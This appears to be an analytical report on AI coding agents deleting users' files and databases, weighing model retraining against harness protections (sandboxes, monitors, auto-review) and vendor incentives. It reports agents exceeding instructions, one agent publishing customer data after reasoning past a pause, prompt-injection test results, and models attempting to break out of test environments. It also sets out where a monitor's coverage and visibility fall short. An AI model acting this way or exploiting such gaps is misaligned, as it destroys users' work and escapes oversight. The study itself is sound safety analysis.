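OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behavior, and the company writes in the system card that there is "no substitute" for it. OpenAI clearly prefers to rely on the model rather than the software around it, yet every repair Sottiaux announced in July was to the harness, at least partly because retraining is slow.

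For Astra, OpenAI also combined training with monitoring of all the model's tool use outside the company. The new system is based on the monitoring OpenAI uses for its own staff. OpenAI had tightened its internal controls after the attack on Hugging Face.

The monitor checks the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, such as a destructive change nobody requested. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the session. In some products, the user can then review the agent's actions and decide whether to continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

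Auto-review checks an action before it runs, whereas this monitor works alongside the agent and, as OpenAI concedes, may react only after the damage is done. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a monitor that took longer to notice it could only have reported the loss. In the case of the virtual machines, the monitor might have stopped Sol after the first one.

The monitor's main advantage is its coverage. OpenAI runs it with the model rather than offering it as a permission mode in Codex, so it presumably also covers people who work in full-access mode and have turned everything else off. Coverage has gaps for developers who use Astra through OpenAI's APIs. OpenAI doesn't monitor the older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses API, some requests include nothing that links them into one session, and for those the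 monitor can send an alert but can't pause the work.

Astra's less revealing reasoning is a problem here too. GPT-5.6 Sol had described its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5, which made them easier for a monitor to catch. On OpenAI's test of destructive actions, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, even when it was equally long. The effect on file deletions is probably limited, because the monitor also reads the commands, and OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually recognizable from those alone.

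### Did removing the prompt cause the deletions?

OpenAI removed the prompt and changed the model at the same time, so the timing is not enough to blame the prompt's removal for the fall in the overwriting score and the files users lost within days. OpenAI's published failure rates on the overwriting test cover only two of the four combinations of model and prompt needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

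| Overwriting failures | With the cautionary prompt | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% (April) | Not established |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not established | 17% (July) |

If GPT-5.5 would also have failed 17% of the time without the prompt, the prompt could explain the whole difference, but if it would still have failed 10% of the time, the new model would be responsible. In July OpenAI gave a slightly different failure rate for GPT-5.5, 12%, but did not say whether the model had its prompt. If it didn't, the prompt had barely lowered the failure rate.

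In the workplace tests, adding the confirmation policy to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions from 2.9% to zero, so it is plausible that removing the old coding prompt did harm. But the confirmation policy tells the model to stop and ask before particular steps, and the old prompt may have worked quite differently. The part that OpenAI described in February dealt with edits that conflict with the user's. That instruction would probably not have stopped an agent from deleting `$HOME` by mistake while trying to remove its own temporary files, because no conflicting edit is involved.

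Similar losses had happened before GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reported that on March 7 Codex had deleted files from the desktop and several project folders while running GPT-5.4 in full-access mode. Another user in the thread had asked the agent, also running GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary project files. It went through the whole C: drive and erased about 700 GB. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a third case, in which a misplaced backslash caused a command meant to delete temporary Python folders to erase a drive.

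These are users' own accounts, and the first gives no cause. But OpenAI had deployed its earlier models with the extra prompting, so the prompting evidently didn't prevent every accident of this kind. It may still have made them rarer. Nobody can check this from public reports, because Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare without giving the number of deletions or sessions. A new flagship model also attracts more users and press attention, so complaints could rise even if the risk per task stayed the same.

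Greater persistence better explains some of the incidents, such as the substituted virtual machines and Kudish's unrequested cleanup. OpenAI suspects it also helped cause the severity-3 actions. But persistence and the missing prompt may not be entirely separate causes, because OpenAI presented more autonomy and less cautionary prompting as parts of the same change.

The best-supported cause is the users' settings. Codex's default sandbox would have protected most of the files when Sol tried to delete a home directory. Full access explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why Sol attempted it.

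OpenAI could answer much of the question by running both models on the same tasks, with and without the old prompt. It already runs such paired comparisons on tens of thousands of tasks, and it has run the workplace tests with and without a cautionary prompt.

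## Tests that separate the model's effect from the harness's

A crossed test runs the same tasks with two models in each of two harness settings. The difference between the settings for one model is the harness's effect, and the difference between the models in one setting is the model's. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that if two agents differ in both model and harness, nobody can tell which difference mattered. OpenAI has not published a crossed test for its old coding prompt.

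Incident reports can't replace this test. Zhong and colleagues often found both the model and the harness at fault, but a report can't show whether another model in the same harness would also have deleted the files.

A crossed test can also check whether the terms in the formula for expected damage are independent. If they are, a better harness should reduce harm by the same proportion for any model. If the proportions differ a lot, the harness's effect depends on the model, and any measurement of that effect applies only to the model tested.

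### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared Claude Code and Codex under prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per combination. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

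The Claude figures cover Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The effects in the table are differences in percentage points.

| Successful attacks | Full-access mode | With automated reviewer | Effect of the setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% | −13.20 |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code (average) | 0.09% | 0% | −0.09 |
| Effect of switching to Claude | −18.94 | −5.83 | |

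For GPT-5.6 Sol, the stricter setting, which adds a reviewer, prevented 69% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. Switching to the Claude models in full-access mode, which has no reviewer, prevented more than 99%.

How much of the effect belongs to the model and how much to the reviewer depends on which changes first. The success rate falls by 19.03 points from the worst combination to the best. If the model changes first, it accounts for 18.94 of those points and the reviewer for 0.09. If the reviewer changes first, the reviewer accounts for 13.20 points and the model for 5.83.

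The Claude row provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode works. Attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about 2 times in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had hardly anything left to block. Measuring the reviewer's effect would take attacks that fool the model more often. Such attacks apparently exist. Willison (2026) reported in August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found one that, by his account, beats auto mode 80% of the time.

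Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the true rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But if each scenario nearly always gives the same result, there are effectively only 72 observations, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

#### Is the model effect really the model's?

In the table's bottom row, the harnesses and reasoning settings differ as well as the models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the Claude models ran in Claude Code, with different system prompts and tools, though Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a lower setting, "high".

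The top row is a cleaner comparison because the model and the product stay the same. But the reviewer may not account for all 13.20 points, since Auto-review normally works with Codex's sandbox, which full-access mode removes.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the models in the results had faced them before. It is unclear whether this tuning made the attacks easier or harder for the newer Claude models to resist. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date.

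Resisting an attacker and avoiding an accident are different skills, so a model that is good at the first can still delete a database by mistake. In the incidents rebuilt by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of sessions without an attacker. Across their five models, the harm rate ranged from 0% to 28% with untrusted instructions and from 20% to 31% without an attacker, so the choice of model mattered much more for injection than for accidents.

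### Crossing models and harnesses

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did not run Claude in Codex or GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code, although this would better separate the model's effect from the harness's. The paper explains that each harness drops the other vendor's hidden reasoning when it sends the conversation back to the model, so the model would lose its earlier reasoning at every step.

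One solution is to run the models in a neutral harness. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its vendor's harness and in the same neutral one. The design is right, but the test measures how well the agents write code, not whether they cause damage.

Another solution is to compare two models from one vendor. Feng and colleagues tested 11 models in up to five harnesses on 212 tasks, most of which contain an attack. They ran each task four times and counted it as a failure if any run caused verified harm. To avoid rewarding agents for being incapable, they scored only tasks where the agent had completed a harmless version all four times. They tested each of two Claude models in both Claude Code and Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple open-source harness.

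| Tasks with verified harm | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 20.9% |

The newer model reduced harm by 56% in one harness and 60% in the other. Using Claude Code instead of the other harness reduced it by 19% with the older model and 27% with the newer one. Each change had a similar enough proportional effect in both cases to fit the formula reasonably well, and the model clearly mattered more than the harness.

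Other models in the same study don't fit this pattern. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in the simple Mini-SWE-agent harness, 42.7% in Claude Code and 77.0% in Codex. So Claude Code was safer than Mini-SWE-agent when running Claude but more dangerous when running GLM-5.3.

Feng and colleagues suspect that instructions to persist are part of the reason. Codex's system prompt instructs the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex session, the model Kimi-K3 recognized that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness's settings ruled out asking for confirmation and published the data. In another run with the same instruction, it stopped. A harness can therefore increase the harm a model attempts (*a*) as well as reduce how much of it gets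 through (*u*).

Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and both the approval prompts and the sandbox in Codex, so their figures compare prompts, tools and agent loops, but not the protections vendors built to stop bad commands.

### When nobody is attacking

Three benchmarks from 2026 vary the harness on harmless requests, where the danger is that the agent does more than the user wanted. Their results differ on how much the harness matters.

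For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. The researchers used fixed rules, rather than another model, to judge whether the agent went too far. They ran three models in each of four harnesses, including the open-source agent OpenHands, with permission checks off.

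| Runs with an overeager action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Changing only the harness moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 26.6 points, while the largest gap between two models in one harness was 15.9 points. OpenHands completed about 75% of the tasks, slightly more than the other harnesses, so its low rates did not come from doing less. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to its tendency to ask before continuing.

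The user's wording also affected the results. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and GLM-4.6's from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger set, where many other details also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

In *SNARE*, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested each of the same four harnesses with five models, for a total of 10,000 runs. They attribute 56% of the explained variation to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to particular pairings of the two. But the harnesses ranked very differently than in the first benchmark, with OpenHands going from the safest to the most dangerous. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%, compared with 1.1% in the first benchmark.

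The scoring may explain much of the reversal. *SNARE* also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file without being asked, even one the user wouldn't mind. A harness that leaves notes or temporary files behind could score badly without destroying anything. The second benchmark also puts mild pressure on the agent and concentrates on the scenarios that most often trigger overeager behavior. Both studies suggest the harness has a large effect, but they don't establish which harness is safer.

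Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, found almost no harness effect when they ran 13 models on the same 100 tasks in three harnesses. The average harm rates were 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%. The models differed far more, from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1 on the full set of 716 tasks. On the 186 tasks with no attacker and no warning to overlook, the range was narrower, from 60.2% to 75.9%.

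These results are easier to reconcile given what each study counted as the harness. Hu and colleagues compared three fairly plain agent loops in the same test environment, whereas Qu and colleagues compared finished products, each with its own prompts and ways of working. Replacing the loop alone seems to change little. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an analysis of 60,112 results on general safety tests, also reports that the software around the model has a small effect on average, but larger effects that differ by test.

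Percentages of variation are a poor guide for a vendor because they depend on which products the researchers chose. Adding one very reckless model to *SNARE* would raise the share of variation attributed to the model without changing any of the harnesses.

Resisting attacks better doesn't guarantee fewer accidents either. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 150 ordinary scripting tasks. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent did this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task but caused harm in 72.0% of cases, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order was reversed in the mostly adversarial tasks of Feng and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.9% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol at 63.6% in Codex.

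Chen and colleagues built the tasks from cases where weaker models had already caused harm, so the rates are much higher than in everyday work. Their human reviewers also rejected 4 of the 25 tasks they sampled. The gap between these two models is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### Protections tested on rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing real protections against accidents, using rebuilt incidents. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions without a defense, and in 1% to 7% with one taken from the incident report or the vendor's later repair, such as separate production credentials. Even the worst model with a defense caused harm less often than the best model without one.

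This comparison favors the harness somewhat. Only 62 of the 108 rebuilt incidents have a defended version, about half of all incidents involve an attacker, and the researchers chose each defense knowing what had gone wrong. The most effective defenses also left tasks unfinished. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the 135 sessions caused harm, but GPT-5.6 Luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, and it didn't get tired as a person would.

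One harness change worked much better for some models than for others. The researchers selected incidents that each model had usually repeated, and added a warning about the hazard and its consequence to every tool output. In the Replit case, it warned that the tests would wipe the production database. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, while some of the other models still did so in up to 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the rates were between 83% and 98%. A vendor therefore can't assume that a repair tested on one model will work on the next. A harness can also add such a warning only if someone already knows about the hazard.

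Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the destructive incidents in the commercial products, without approval prompts. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. In the researchers' own simple loop, the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions, respectively. All the harm in the products came from one incident, in which the agent copied the placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. With so few sessions, the test could miss a moderate difference, but nothing suggests that a commercial harness prevents accidents once the user turns off approval prompts.

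Overall, the choice of incident explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and the choice of model explained 2%. All five models were fairly recent, so including an older one would probably have raised the model's share.

### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic compared two permission modes in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a production database has a severity of 7.

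Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action, of at least that severity, that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%, or 62% lower. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the Trajectory Labs results, these figures include accidents.

However, these percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 950 manual sessions in total but 2,500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%.

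The users probably differed as well, because auto mode was optional at the time. Those who chose it may have been more experienced, have worked on less delicate systems or have used newer models, and any of these could reduce harm without the reviewer blocking anything. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any adjustment for these differences.

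A fair test would assign the permission mode at random. Without random assignment, the change of default on August 14 still allows a comparison, because Anthropic switched individual and Team plans about a month before it planned to switch Enterprise customers. If serious harm per session, flagged or not, fell more on individual and Team plans during that month, users' own choices would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

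### The missing comparisons for accidental data loss

No published test appears to run two models on the same benign but risky tasks, with and without a commercial product's sandbox or reviewer. Wu and colleagues changed the reviewer in Claude Code but kept the model fixed. OpenAI's workplace tests compared two models, but varied the prompt rather than the sandbox or reviewer, and three of the four combinations of model and prompt produced no destructive actions. According to *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), researchers have done little to test the protections built into coding agents. It cites one study that compares authorization policies within a single harness, on only five Python repair tasks.

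The benchmarks also count a deleted file as harm whether or not the user could restore it, so checkpoints, rollback and Railway's 48-hour delay don't improve a score. A test that lets users try to recover could measure how much these features lower *r*, the share of damage that is permanent. It would need real people, because recovery depends on whether users try it, as in Lemkin's case.

These tests need not be prohibitively expensive. Wang and colleagues can rerun all their rebuilt incidents on a new model for between $0.54 and $47. Rare accidents require more runs. If one combination of model and harness destroys data in 2% of runs and another in 1%, researchers need about 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four combinations would take about 9,200 runs, roughly a sixth of the number of tasks OpenAI used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

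## Which fixes the commercial incentives favored

Vendors have had to choose between retraining the model and changing the harness without good evidence about which prevents more data loss for the money. Their choice could therefore also depend on how fast a fix ships, whether the company can change the model at all, what it can show customers, who takes the blame and how often the agent has to stop. Vendors rarely publish their reasons, so most of the motives below are inferred from what companies did, and one action often fits several motives.

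### Speed

If vendors picked the quickest repair, harness changes would come first and retraining would follow with a later model. That is roughly what happened. Replit released separate databases a day after Masad's public reply, and Railway extended its deletion delay within a week. The repairs Sottiaux announced after the GPT-5.6 deletions didn't have to wait for a new model either. OpenAI's broad changes to training arrived with Astra, eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

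Harness work isn't always quick, though. Replit needed 47 days for its planning-only mode. Shutting down its old shared databases took nearly eleven months, presumably because customers' apps depended on them. That was longer than OpenAI took to replace its flagship model.

A company that rents its model can also switch quickly to a newer one. Anthropic says in a case study that Replit launched new versions of its agent on the same day as new Anthropic models. When Replit moved its Power mode to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, everyone who selected that mode got the new model automatically. If the supplier has trained the new model to be more careful, the renter's customers benefit at once.

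Speed therefore explains the order of the repairs better than the choice between them. A vendor that cared only about speed would have stopped once the harness fix was out and the complaints had died down, but OpenAI went on to change its training.

### Ownership

Neither Replit nor Cursor could retrain Claude, the model involved in both Lemkin's and PocketOS's losses. Replit has since added another supplier. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Free Mode, the default for Replit's paying subscribers since August 2026, runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A week later, Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) announced that the harness would pick a model for each task.

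Replit's repairs fit the ownership explanation well, because they all changed the harness or the hosting. But a renter still influences *a*, the chance that the model attempts something harmful, because it chooses which model its customers use. In OpenAI's overwriting test, Luna destroyed the user's changes in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for the more expensive Sol. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Luna was "very powerful and reliable", and that an 80% price cut had made Free Mode possible. Replit says it balances quality, speed and cost when it chooses a model. It doesn't mention destructive actions, though it may count them under quality.

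The test covers only conflicting edits, and Replit sends harder tasks to stronger models, so the 27% is not an estimate for Replit's customers. The result does show that a decision about price can also affect safety.

Switching between models makes harness protections that work with any model more valuable. Separate databases do, whereas the warnings that Wang and colleagues tested worked well on one model and poorly on others. Replit has kept investing in protections that don't depend on the model, though it hasn't given switching as a reason. Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, describes how the company rebuilt its sandbox, partly for stronger isolation, around microVMs, which are small virtual machines that each have their own operating system kernel.

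#### What Cursor trains

Cursor uses other companies' models and also trains its own. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, further on code, then using reinforcement learning in the same harness its customers use. If not owning the model were the main obstacle to retraining, Cursor should be able to correct Composer's unwanted behavior by retraining it.

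Retraining does fix some bad habits. Cursor's researchers rewarded good coding style and communication, and they penalized poor tool calls, such as adding items to a to-do list and never finishing them. They also watched for new habits during training. When the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to do everything through the terminal, they could add a reward to discourage it while training was still under way. None of the habits Cursor gives as examples involves deleted data.

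| Company | Models in its agent | Models it could retrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Anthropic's Claude; OpenAI's Luna since August 2026 | Neither of these |
| Cursor | Claude and other companies' models; its own Composer | Composer |
| Google (Gemini CLI) | Its own Gemini | All |
| OpenAI (Codex) | Its own GPT models | All |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Its own Claude models | All |

Cursor seems to have trained its own model mostly for financial reasons and independence. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) calls this a strategic necessity, because Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, and both sell cheap flat-rate plans that limit what Cursor can charge. Amplifying, a site that compiles data on coding tools, traces the push to January 2026 and the success of Claude Code.

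Cursor's dependence on outside models turned out to be a risk. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The market research firm IDC (2026) noted that OpenAI was giving up revenue, which suggests that it values control over how its best models reach developers. IDC expected Cursor to depend more on Anthropic.

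Cursor (2026) announced that it would use SpaceX's computing power to build stronger and cheaper models, and pointed to the newly released Grok 4.6 as an early result. The company can now do more retraining than it could when PocketOS lost its database, but it's unclear whether it will use that capacity to prevent destructive actions. Google's example is not encouraging, because Google owned both the harness and the model when Gemini CLI lost Gupta's files, and the public reports don't establish that it changed either.

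### Proof

According to The Stack, Masad wrote that separate databases would "categorically" prevent a deletion like Lemkin's. A model developer can't honestly promise that training would do so.

A vendor would need about 30,000 sessions without a loss to show with 95% confidence that its agent destroys data in fewer than one session in 10,000, and it would have to repeat the test for the next model. To show that separate databases work, it can tell the agent to delete a live table and let the customer watch the command fail. That demonstration tests only one way to delete the data, and PocketOS's agent found a different way.

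Improvements to a rare failure are hard to detect even with plenty of data. ZenML, whose database collects accounts of AI systems in use, reports that Replit tests most changes to its agent in controlled comparisons on real users, including new prompts, tools, harness revisions and different models. Replit tracks whether users continue, what they spend, how they seem to feel and whether they ship anything. If data loss happened in one session in 10,000 and a new version halved it, Replit would need about 470,000 sessions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could detect a slight increase in the agent's speed much sooner. To detect the drop in data loss, Replit would also have to record data loss, which is not among the measures ZenML lists.

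Vendors act as if business customers want controls they can inspect and set. Replit lets administrators decide which models their staff may use. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for smaller plans, it initially left out Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. One customer, Garner Health, had already used the administrator settings to turn on auto mode for all 550 employees.

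This doesn't show that any buyer chose a product because of a separate database or a sandbox. Forlini reports that enterprise customers worry about the return on their AI spending.

The explanation also fits the largest vendors poorly. Anthropic promoted auto mode with the block rates from its study of testers, and OpenAI published avoidance scores for one model after another. Claude Code's sandbox stayed off by default, even though a sandbox is much easier to demonstrate than a percentage. Proof probably mattered more to Replit. Its customers had just read that its agent had deleted a database, and they needed a reason to believe it couldn't happen again.

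### Responsibility

Permission settings let a vendor blame the user after a loss, because the user chose full access or clicked "approve". If vendors mainly wanted to avoid blame, they would cite those choices and leave the product unchanged.

Amazon came closest to blaming the user when it called the Kiro incident "user error", but it still introduced mandatory peer review. Railway could have pointed to its documentation, which said that API deletions were permanent, but it changed the API instead. Sottiaux stressed that most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened in full-access mode, but added that OpenAI didn't want them in that mode either. Masad didn't blame Lemkin, though The Stack suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual.

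Vendors still do a milder form of the same thing in the advice they give. OpenAI told users of GPT-5.6 to supervise the agent's work, particularly over long sessions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. The advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with products whose main attraction is that nobody has to watch them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, drawing on Cursor's data, reports that developers accept almost half of AI changes without reviewing them manually. Those changes are mostly code edits, which are easier to reverse than a deleted database, but a vendor still can't rely on a review that users often skip.

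Auto mode moves responsibility toward the vendor. With manual approval, a person authorized the command that did the damage. In auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer can wrongly allow a deletion that nobody else checked. A company intent on keeping the blame with its users would be unlikely to have made auto mode the normal way to start Claude Code. Legal liability is separate and depends on contracts and courts.

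So vendors' wish to avoid blame shows up in how they describe incidents and in the warnings they attach, but it is a poor predictor of which repairs they chose.

### The pull toward autonomy

The best-documented commercial pressure is the demand for agents that work longer without stopping. This demand favors any fix, whether to the model or the harness, that prevents damage without interrupting anyone, and it particularly discourages approval prompts.

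Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI openly cite the "large productivity costs" of approval prompts and complain that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to contact a website. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer stops with Auto-review, but that figure counts interruptions rather than finished work, so it doesn't show how much developers' productivity changed.

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, those using it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). But these users chose auto mode, and keen users may already have been more productive, so some of the difference may have existed before they adopted it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after, or whether it adjusted for anything. Pull requests also vary in size and quality.

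The 25% figure is better read as a selling point than as a measurement of what auto mode does, though the effect could still be real. An agent that waits for approval while its user is away gets nothing done, and Anthropic's customer Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

#### Who pays for a longer run

Several vendors earn more when an agent does more. According to Amplifying's *replit agent*, Replit's Core plan costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and includes $25 of credits. Beyond that, Replit charges for the agent's work based on its complexity and the model used. Cursor's plans run from $20 to $200 a month, and Amplifying says usage there is tied to the models' own prices.

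Replit (2026) took this further in November with Missions, in which a customer sets a goal, a budget and some boundaries, and a swarm of agents works toward the goal. In Replit's own example, agents built a monitoring system in two days within a budget of $3,000, which is also what ten years of the Core plan would cost. Replit suggests goals such as "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers", for which the agents have to choose the approach. Missions would be nearly useless if the customer had to approve every command.

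On a flat subscription, if a user leaves Claude Code running all night, Anthropic pays for the computing power and that month's fee stays the same. The vendor gains later if the user keeps the plan or upgrades.

Anthropic's decision to stop charging for the reviewer has two plausible explanations. The reviewer uses a few extra tokens (the units of text by which vendors meter use) for each tool call it checks. While Anthropic charged for them, auto mode was slightly more expensive than full-access mode, which has no reviewer. Dropping the charge removed a reason to pick the less safe setting. It also removed a reason to hesitate to use auto mode for long tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a benefit in the same announcement. The change applied immediately to the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and Anthropic planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers about a month later.

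#### Revenue and competition

A lot of money was at stake in 2026. According to Amplifying, Claude Code's revenue was running at over $2.5 billion a year in February. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and counts GE Aerospace and Rivian among its customers, passed $1 billion a year in revenue in September (Cognition, 2026). Anthropic's case study of Replit reports that the company's annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $240 million, and prominently states that Replit's agent can work for more than six hours "without human intervention".

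These figures show that customers pay for coding agents, but not how much of the demand depends on autonomy. Cursor's managers evidently thought a lot of it did. *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a Forbes article, describes a company meeting on January 5 titled "War Time". Over the holidays, employees had found that with Claude Opus 4.5, developers no longer needed to review every line and could hand whole features to an autonomous agent. Cursor had built its product around a person and an AI editing code together.

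#### How well the repairs fit

Most of the repairs seem chosen to avoid interrupting users. Railway added a delay instead of the confirmation step Crane had asked for. Replit separated its databases so the agent could keep working on test data. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a reviewer approve the agent's actions instead of the user.

Vendors also run these tools on their own work, so they bear some of the losses. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review sessions account for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processes inside OpenAI. Anthropic uses auto mode by default internally, and describes a session where the reviewer stopped Claude from killing processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software) and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. A company would be reckless to rely on its reviewer for its own work if it expected the reviewer to fail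 often.

Two repairs go against the pattern. Amazon's peer review makes engineers wait for a colleague, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes pause legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes delays to parts of the model's development and release while the company strengthened those safeguards. Both vendors had been hurt directly, Amazon by an interruption to its own service and OpenAI by its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack became a more pressing concern because OpenAI's chief worry about Astra was its much stronger hacking skills. Companies may accept more friction when the next accident could harm them as well as their customers, though two cases are not enough to establish this.

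### Why model owners retrain as well

The same demand for autonomy gives a model's owner a reason to retrain it. A model that never tries to delete the wrong folder doesn't need a prompt, a block or a retry. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 both to protect users' work and to act more autonomously.

A fix to the model also benefits other companies' products built on it, such as Cursor, whose customers would have gained nothing from a repair to Claude Code's harness. According to Amplifying, Cursor reportedly accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue at one point.

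Beyond reducing friction, OpenAI wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger its monitoring, according to *Path to Astra*. One of its tests used extremely hard hacking tasks that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. A model like Astra needs fewer interruptions from the harness, provided it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

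### Does training for persistence work against caution?

Customers want an agent that finishes the job. Training can make a model persistent enough to do that, but a persistent model may also find a way forward that the user would have forbidden. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did this.

Vendors also treat too much caution as a fault. OpenAI's system card includes a test for "unnecessary confirmation-seeking as task avoidance", in which the agent asks permission although the task is clear and no policy requires it. OpenAI groups this test with the one for destructive actions and treats both behaviors as misalignment. This is reasonable because an agent that asks about everything is tiresome and teaches people to click "approve". But the model has to learn when to ask, and even a careful person might misjudge that on a vague request such as "clean up the branches".

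Cursor's training offers a more precise example. Its researchers subtract a penalty from the reward for the effort an attempt takes:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x combines several measures of effort, including how much text the model produces and how many tool calls it makes, while k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each extra step adds more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that developers notice wasted effort most on easy requests.

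Suppose that x counts only tool calls, with k = 1 and q = 0.5. The fourth tool call then adds about 0.47 to the penalty, while the hundredth adds about 0.10. In the case of Gupta's request to move some files, a single command to list the new folder would have revealed the problem. That check is one extra tool call on a short task, so a penalty of this shape would discourage it almost five times as strongly as an extra check late in a long session.

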